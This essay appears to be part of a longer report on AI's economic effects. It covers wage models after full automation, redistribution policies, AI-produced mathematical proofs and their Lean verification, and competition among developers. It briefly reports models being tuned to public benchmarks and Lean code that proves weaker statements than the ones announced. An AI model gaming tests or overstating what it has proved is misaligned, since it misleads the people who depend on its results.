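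### The ceiling on wages

Before AGI, people and compute make each other more valuable. A data centre is worth little without engineers, and engineers get more done with a data centre. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, people and compute simply add up. Leaving aside any work that only people still do, output becomes

Y = v × (Q + H),

where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and v is what one unit of compute produces. An hour of human bookkeeping frees 40 units of compute for something else, so it is worth exactly what those 40 units can produce. Each worker is in effect a small addition to the stock of compute.

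Nobody can therefore earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If that compute rents for $2 an hour, they can earn at most $2 an hour. People who do the same work as machines would earn the full $2, because employers would compete for anyone cheaper. People in jobs that machines don't do would earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise employers would switch to compute.

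Restrepo writes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". Human work would always be worth something in his model, because it would always save some compute. But the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would shrink towards zero as compute grew and the number of people didn't. It can be no larger than

H / (Q + H).

He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If 8 billion people are worth 10^17 each, H is 8 × 10^26. With total compute of 10^30, the labour share is at most about 0.08%, compared with about 60% in the United States today. Estimates of the brain's capacity vary so much that the limit could be ten times higher or lower. (Lichtenberg gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined, but it is the upper estimate for one brain.)

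The paper's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to this result. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but if labour's share were 0.08%, the same stoppage would reduce output by about 0.04%.

Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10^21, roughly a millionth of what human brains provide on the same assumptions. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports that the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If all computing capacity grew that fast, it would reach 10^30 in 25 years.

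In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that such growth can last. The performance per dollar of computer chips improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, although the chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. The response also cites an estimate that people would remain cheaper than machines for decades at some visual tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

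### Why average pay could still rise

If compute can replace an hour of anyone's work for $2, someone who earns $25 an hour today could earn at most $2, but that $2 might buy far more than it does now. Something that takes ten hours of human work to make would cost at most $20 to make with compute, and competition would keep its price at or below $20. Ten hours' pay at $2 an hour would still buy it, as ten hours' pay did before AGI.

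Restrepo proves a general version of this by imagining a region without AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved there and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce 1% of what everyone used to produce, and so earn their old wages. He assumes that markets are competitive, so workers earn what they add to output, and no rearrangement of workers could raise total output. Since moving these workers to the region can't raise output, they must already add at least as much where they are, and earn at least their old wages.

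This is true of workers as a group, but some of them could lose badly. Suppose a basket of goods takes five hours of a clerk's work and five hours of an engineer's, and before AGI they split it equally. AGI can then replace the clerk for $2 an hour and the engineer for $20. The basket now costs at most $110, which is what the two earn in those ten hours, so together they can still afford it. But at that price the clerk's $10 buys only one eleventh of the basket, down from half.

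The losses could also come suddenly. If a shortage of compute limits automation, machines take over a worker's easiest tasks first, she moves to harder ones, and her pay changes gradually. If software is the limit instead, she may earn a large premium for years because no machine can do her job, then lose that premium as soon as one can. Restrepo finds that even total wages can fall when this happens.

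Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain. The proof compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so full automation could leave them worse off than they are now, even if they were still better off than workers without computers. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

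They also question whether workers would still be paid what they add to output. If the shareholders of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics, they might change the rules in their favour. The proof depends on competitive markets, so it would then no longer apply.

Another problem is that people in the region without AGI would need land, energy and materials, and AI companies could outbid them. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, Benzell compares the argument to the idea that anyone can always go into the forest and make a knife out of wood, when a powerful AI might already have taken all the wood.

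Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from such resources would still rise. But that total could rise even if wages fell, leaving workers who own none of these resources worse off.

### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett builds his argument on this kind of scarcity. He starts from a standard formula for national output,

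Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories, roads and machinery. AI that can do any job counts as labour, so L includes AI workers as well as people. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Suppose a is 0.6, and AI increases the amount of labour a hundredfold while capital and technology stay the same. The wage falls to about 16% of its old level, because a hundred times as many workers share the same factories and roads. Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a while, since the world's computing power doubles every few years but doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

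If capital also rises a hundredfold, the effect on the wage depends on b. When b is 0.4, the two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and the wage doesn't change. When b is 0.3, doubling both less than doubles output, and the wage falls to about 63% of its original level.

The missing 0.1 could be land. A second Earth with the same people, machines and land would double total output. But investors can only add workers and machines, so each worker has less and less land.

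| How capital and land enter the formula (a = 0.6) | Wage after a 100-fold rise in labour | Wage after a million-fold rise in labour |
|---|---|---|
| Capital stays fixed | 16% | 0.4% |
| Capital rises equally, land doesn't matter (b = 0.4) | 100% | 100% |
| Capital rises equally, land counts for 0.05 (b = 0.35) | 79% | 50% |
| Capital rises equally, land counts for 0.1 (b = 0.3) | 63% | 25% |

Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that their share isn't noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5%, even a million-fold expansion of labour and capital would only halve wages, and doubling total factor productivity (A) would offset that. But if some resource had no good substitute, its share could rise towards 100% as machines multiplied. They don't expect such a hard limit soon, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at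 which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

Before the Industrial Revolution, scarce farmland kept most people poor, but wages could fall only so far. If workers couldn't afford to eat, some died, and the survivors could earn more. AI workers would remove that limit, because they would be worth running as long as their output paid for their electricity. If a person needs more energy than an AI system that does the same work, wages could settle below the cost of food.

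Better technology could offset all this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he doesn't expect it to do so forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expects the shortage of land and energy to push wages down once progress slows. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years.

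The argument about physical limits is stronger than these odds. A century of 1% growth raises productivity only 2.7-fold, which would not bring it to a physical limit. Reaching such limits within a century would require AI to speed up research enormously, and wages could rise a long way in the meantime. Benzell, who also worries about scarce resources, gives a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

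Barnett stresses that he is writing about wages, not living standards. People could still live comfortably if they had investments, state support or charity.

### What the disagreement depends on

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, worked out which assumptions make wages rise or fall. In his simplest case, with one kind of labour and one kind of capital, wages reliably fall only if machines are perfect or nearly perfect substitutes for people and doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output. If output does double, and people are still even slightly better at some tasks than at others relative to machines, an abundance of machines raises wages. Barnett replied in the comments that the two conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and that he found them fairly plausible.

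Wages can also fall when land is plentiful, if robots draw capital away from workers. A builder earns more with a crane, but if the same steel and motors would earn more in a robot, investors would fund robots instead. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which robots work alone in one sector and people use equipment in another. If equipment accounts for a third of output in the human sector, quadrupling the robots' productivity halves wages. Wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. Wages can't fall this way in Restrepo's model, because workers there need no equipment that would compete with robots for capital.

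All of these models predict that the labour share would become tiny. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) describes how this might not happen. Someone with warehouses full of cars and clothes would probably prefer a concert ticket to another full warehouse. If people lose interest in machine-made goods as these become abundant, while the number of human performers stays limited, spending could shift to performers until nearly all income went to labour.

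But the essay concludes that this probably won't happen. Other things would stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, and governments might always want more weapons. People also have limited time. Going to a concert leaves less time for machine-made entertainment, and few commuters would switch to horses, even for free, because the trip would take too long. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up less than 0.6% of US output, so this kind of work would have to grow enormously to support the labour share.

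### Who would receive the income

In Restrepo's model, if workers receive 0.08% of income, the owners of compute receive the other 99.92%. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate AI software from the chips and robots that run it. Software can spread almost instantly to all the available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. They expect hardware's share of income to approach 100%, while software's share might rise sharply for a time and then fall towards zero.

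If they are right, a developer that owned only models would eventually earn very little, unless it had no good rivals.

Either way, the income would go to far fewer people than wages do now, because everyone has a brain to earn wages with, but capital is owned very unequally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

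Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing the income, assuming that AI remains under human control. Two of the main proposals are basic income, which pays everyone the same amount of cash, and basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in companies. In the table, the government pays out the proceeds of each tax or permit as a basic income.

| Policy | Effect on income inequality after full automation | A weakness |
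|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | Lower | Fails if people can sell their stakes |
| Tax on capital, including compute and robots | Lower | Owners may move capital abroad |
| Permits to build compute and robots | Lower | A few people still own the machines |
| Tax on land or energy | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower | Misses whatever AI systems use for other purposes |
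| Tax on the use of AI models | None in the long run | The software's share of income shrinks |

A tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first, while developers were still earning a lot. A government that came to rely on the revenue would later have to tax something else.

Basic income has to rise with the income from capital, or it will become trivial as the economy grows. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby against such increases. Basic capital rises automatically and gives people property instead of an allowance, which might make them less dependent on the current government. But a government could also change the terms of stakes that people aren't allowed to sell.

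These policies are harder for a country that owns few chips and no leading models, because much of the income goes abroad before the country can tax it. One proposal is to make companies contribute to a public fund in proportion to their sales in the country. A foreign developer might pay if the market were large enough, but it could also threaten to withdraw its service.

Companies that would gain from AGI also recognise the problem. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) describes the central challenge as making sure people share widely in the gains. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing what it earns.

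### Observations that would tell the models apart

A falling labour share wouldn't show who is right, because Restrepo, Barnett and Trammell all expect one. Pay can even rise as labour's share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019.

How fast the economy adds capital would be more informative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The effect on the average wage depends on how much capital investors add when the price of renting it rises by 1%.

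| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Average wage in 2030, compared with no AI | Net return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% lower | 10.3% |
| 3% (their main assumption) | 9.7% higher | 8.3% |
| 6% | 18.3% higher | 7.5% |
| No limit | 30.1% higher | 6.5% |

High returns on capital and falling wages would suggest that AI workers were multiplying faster than the factories, power lines and equipment they need, as in Barnett's example with fixed capital. If the share of income going to owners of land and energy also climbed well above 5%, his long-run argument would look stronger. Restrepo's conclusion about average pay would be more plausible if investment kept pace with the growth in AI workers and resources stayed cheap.

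Pay in jobs that machines have fully mastered would be another test of the two models. In Restrepo's model, real pay in these jobs eventually levels off, even as the economy keeps growing. In Barnett's, it keeps falling as AI workers multiply, unless technology improves fast enough to compensate. The two predictions could look alike for years, because Restrepo also expects pay to fall at first in many of these jobs.

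Korinek, who works at Anthropic, expects to see in the next year or two how quickly AI is improving and spreading through the economy, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But his scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, and an unrelated recession could hide the early signs.

They also leave out rapid progress in robotics. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher because machines can't yet do them. A rise in the average wage by 2030 might therefore mean only that robotics had advanced more slowly than AI for cognitive work. The wages of electricians and carers once robots can do their work would be much better evidence of what people would earn if machines could do everything.

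## How much AI already produces that people cannot

The AI in the wage models can do every job, and nobody had built such a system by December 2026. But in mathematics, AI was already solving problems that the best human experts had failed to solve for decades.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) had presented ten results.

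The new results took little human effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription.

The model still failed far more often than it succeeded. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate would be useless in bookkeeping, but it can be valuable in mathematics if somebody can identify the successes, because a failed attempt uses a few hours of compute and a correct result is permanent.

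In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to any given size. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages. The Chinese news article *青年数学家道心破碎* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the work took about six weeks, and that a month earlier the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050.

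Anthropic hadn't expected it so soon either. In August, its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt at the same problem. Claude had made progress on the related question of what share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis. It raised the proven minimum from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic didn't think Claude's methods would lead to a full proof.

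On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, and no method can have a lower exponent. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. For tables with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 3 means a trillion steps and an exponent of 9/4 means a billion, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be so large that a method is never faster in practice, so the theorem doesn't by itself give anyone a faster program.

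Nobody can show that people would never have found these proofs. People can do some of AI's other work in mathematics, but much more slowly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that it took about 20 work-years to turn the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, into a form that a computer could check. In September, an internal Anthropic model did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on the same task, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The model finished before him, but his version was not redundant because he had been using a more modern proof.

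### Finding, checking, understanding and choosing

AI has taken over different parts of mathematical work to very different degrees. Solving a problem can mean finding a proof, checking it, understanding why the result is true, or all three. Someone also has to decide that the problem is worth working on.

| Result | Who found the proof | How people know it is right | Do people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
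| Fermat's Last Theorem | People, in the 1990s | Experts read it, and a computer checked AI's version in 2026 | Yes |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | AI | A short calculation | Yes, but only afterwards |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | AI, using earlier human work | A computer checked the proof and five experts checked the statement | Experts are working on it |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician working with AI | A computer checked it | Not yet |

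The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding, subtracting and multiplying. It held that if a quantity calculated from the rule, its Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then different inputs always give different outputs. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable had produced a rule that breaks the conjecture. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

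(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is always −2, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student could confirm this in an afternoon, but finding the rule was much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that 1,329 coefficients must be zero for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the rule.

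The calculation shows that the conjecture is false but does not explain why. Tao wrote that the rule, presented this way, looks like "a massive miracle". A geometric explanation came later, and he worked through it himself, trying to leave as little as possible unexplained.

Nobody has done this for the Riemann proof. Its computer code is about 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. Mathematicians can already use the theorem without the developer's help, because they only have to know that it is true. But to adapt the proof's methods to another problem, they have to understand them or go back to the AI, which could leave them dependent on its developer.

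People still do most of the explaining when AI proves a theorem. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that at the company Axiom, an AI writes a proof, a separate program checks every step, and human mathematicians then write the academic explanation. That could change quickly, since language models already explain many other things well.

People also chose the famous problems. OpenAI's model received a list of problems, and the failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis began when an Anthropic employee told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. A computer could keep producing true statements about numbers that interest no one. The famous problems matter because generations of mathematicians worked out what else would follow from solving them. AI might also learn to judge which problems matter, but its best-known successes of 2026 didn't depend on that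 ability.

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release called it "the beginning, not the completion". Stange and Harriss (2026), in *Illustration beyond Proof*, similarly treat writing proofs as only part of what mathematicians do. They work on mathematical illustration, which uses computer graphics and other media to convey ideas that symbols alone don't. This is a good reason to think that human mathematics will continue, but it doesn't show how many people universities would pay to do it.

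### How much the AI owed to earlier human work

In October, OpenAI's AI also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. On 25 November, the committee reported that the submission had passed their tests but had not properly credited the earlier work on which its construction rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

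OpenAI had faced complaints about its academic conduct before. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted a critic, Fournier-Facio, who wanted the company to meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it was meeting them and would make small updates to its paper.

Missing credit makes it harder to tell how much the AI did alone. An AI that finished a construction people had mostly built showed less ability than one that started from nothing. Missing credit can also reduce the supply of future ideas. Mathematicians earn posts and grants largely through recognition, so if AI papers use their ideas without credit, universities have less reason to pay for the work that the next model will build on. Nadella's worry that companies will lose their knowledge to AI suppliers applies to researchers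 too, although their results were public from the start.

### Why a proof needs no trust in its maker

Most of the computer-checked proofs use Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write exact statements and proofs. A Lean proof breaks down into tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether the author is honest. According to Lean's creator, people can also export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to rely on his software (de Moura 2026, *Lean*).

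This solves the old problem that no mathematician can personally check every result he or she uses, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". People checking proofs can also miss mistakes for years. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and thousands of journal pages. When Axiom converted the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in one published argument and had to use a different one (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

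Lean can have bugs, and at least one has affected its kernel. But the more common danger is that the code proves something other than what its author announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Someone might state the theorem in Lean for all "natural numbers", forgetting that these include zero in Lean. That statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as well-formed but reject any attempted proof.

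A statement that is true but too weak causes more trouble than a false one, because Lean can accept a proof of it. Around 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might think so.

Douglas and colleagues met the same difficulty with Yang–Mills. They write that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". The first formal statement that OpenAI proposed as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the five-person committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. AI found the proof and a computer checked it, but people still had to decide whether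 it proved the announced theorem.

Checking can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He could presumably have rented one elsewhere, so this is a much weaker form of dependence than needing the AI itself. But writing the code usually does require an AI. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician verify a paper, as long as they subscribe to a frontier model.

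In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into computer-checkable form, but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage.

### Advice, forecasts and designs

Most of what people want from AI comes without such a check. If an AI advises a patient against an operation and she recovers, she can't tell whether she would have recovered sooner with the operation. If an AI gives a 70% chance of a recession and none comes, the forecast may still have been good. Judging the model takes hundreds of forecasts, and the developer may have replaced it by then.

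Product designs can be partly checked. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a given load, but the design relies on assumptions about the soil, the steel and the traffic thirty years from now, so a proof about the bridge would hold only if those assumptions were right.

People could therefore become more dependent on developers for advice than for theorems, even if AI were equally good at both. A customer who can't judge an answer has to trust the developer, pay someone to test it, or ask another company's model, which may have learned the same mistakes from the same sources. She also can't easily tell whether a cheaper model is just as good, which weakens the competition that would otherwise keep prices down.

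### What young mathematicians expect

Mathematicians are among the first people to see AI outperform them at the core of their profession. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026 by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

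Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% of respondents expected academic posts to become harder to get. According to 凤凰网, more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation to do research.

Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all answered before the Riemann proof, so a later survey might have found more pessimism. On the other hand, the survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. It also measured what people expected to do. Many doctoral students left mathematics before AI could prove anything, and the survey counted a drop in someone's chance of staying from 60% to 55% the same as a drop from 60% to zero.

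凤凰网 reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research said they didn't like using it, yet over 60% paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17% of the 268 paid $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT, or $2,400 a year out of a modest stipend. 凤凰网 attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If so, they are still doing mathematics but already need an AI supplier to compete with one another, though most could presumably switch suppliers.

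### AI use in the wider economy

Ordinary businesses have changed much less. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before.

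These figures don't measure how capable AI is. A restaurant might not use AI because it has little paperwork, and a bank might not use it because its lawyers haven't approved it. An employee who uses AI daily hasn't become obsolete either, since someone still pays her to use it. But if AI had already made most human production pointless, far more than 37% of companies would have seen an effect on their profits.

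Physical tests explain part of the gap between mathematics and other research. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial of a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped choose the drug's biological target and the molecule. In the trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo lost about 20. The doctors had to wait twelve weeks however good the AI was, and they still needed a larger trial because this one had so few patients.

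Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. An AI that designed it instantly would save only a fifth of the time. It could do more by choosing better candidates. If one drug in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, a company would need to test half as many drugs for each success. Better drugs might then arrive more often, even though each one still took eight years to test.

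The same applies to an aircraft wing or a battery. Engineers can replace some tests with simulations, but only after comparing the simulations with real wings and batteries. AI would speed up this work most where people already know enough to trust the simulation.

### Signs that other fields are following

If mathematics changed first mainly because its results are easy to check, other fields should follow roughly in order of how easily people can check theirs. Software with an exact specification and computer chip layout would come early, new materials and medicines later, and business strategy or parenting advice later still. If AI overtook the best strategists before it could write reliable software, this explanation would be wrong.

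In medicine, the most convincing evidence would be AI-designed drugs passing large, late-stage trials more often than other drugs for similar diseases. A rise in the number of AI-designed molecules would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether a molecule works until it has been tested.

For services such as law and accountancy, researchers could give similar cases to experts and to AI, hide who handled each one, and compare the outcomes several years later. They would also have to test experts who use AI. If adding an expert to the AI no longer improved the results, firms would have little reason to pay for one, except to satisfy a regulator or a customer who wanted a human.

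Insurers may notice the change before researchers do, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. At present, an insurer would be unlikely to charge a builder less because no engineer had looked at the plans for a bridge.

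## Whether one developer could pull far ahead of its rivals

If people come to rely on AI for advice and designs as well as theorems, the number of good suppliers will matter a lot, because a close rival limits what a developer can charge. So far no leading developer has pulled far ahead of the others, but one might once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

### Three companies with most of the sales

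At the end of 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together received almost 90% of business spending on AI models. A survey by another venture firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share alone at about 56%. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that the survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, who expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Those shares total 89%, so the two firms broadly agree on how concentrated the market is, though neither measured actual spending in 2026.

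Many of these customers use more than one supplier. In the a16z survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in their regular operations and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both.

Market shares can also change within a year. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If those rates held, a company with half OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's growth rate would overtake OpenAI in seven to nine months.

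Three companies can dominate sales even if none of them has a much better product. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in ability for the previous couple of years.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Customers who don't want to buy from any of the three can use open-weight models. To measure how far these lag behind closed models, which customers can't download, researchers check when a closed model first matched a new open-weight model's test score. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed one from February, the lag is four months.

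Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several such estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives one for June 2026, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate for August.

| Date | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
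|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The later lags are longer, but this doesn't show that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the later tests covered narrower skills. The lag in those skills may always have been long.

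The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide for a customer with unusual work.

Even an accurate lag can make open-weight models seem closer to the best closed models than they are. In June, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, as high as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and a customer can't tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open-weight model would reach that score.

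A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is by far the largest open-weight model. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12. Both American models had been on general sale for only a few weeks. But Moonshot published these results itself and could choose which tests to include.

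Over a longer period, open-weight models have become much more competitive. SemiAnalysis gave Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched it by December.

### How a lead of a few months could grow

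Cotra, who works at METR but publishes her forecasts in her own name, thinks the leading companies may not stay close. She argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now, because developers will make more progress in those months.

METR's measurements can show the size of this effect. METR estimates how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which it calls the time horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If progress keeps doubling the task length every d months, a lead of m months multiplies it by

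2^(m/d).

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

At the present pace of progress, if the leader's AI can do 27-hour tasks, the AI of a rival three months behind can do 15-hour tasks. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every month, the rival's AI could only do tasks of about three and a half hours.

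If progress continues at a steady rate, however fast, a developer three months ahead of a rival stays ahead by the same multiple. That multiple grows only while progress is accelerating, and it shrinks if progress later slows. A rival following the same path three months behind would then largely catch up. The leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted, for example by signing customers to long contracts or buying most of the available chips.

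Cotra is more worried about security. She thinks the army and police might need the leading company's AI to protect people from that same AI, or that the company might develop advanced weapons without selling its AI to anyone. Keeping several companies at the same level is one possible remedy, but she points out that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. She prefers other remedies, including requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

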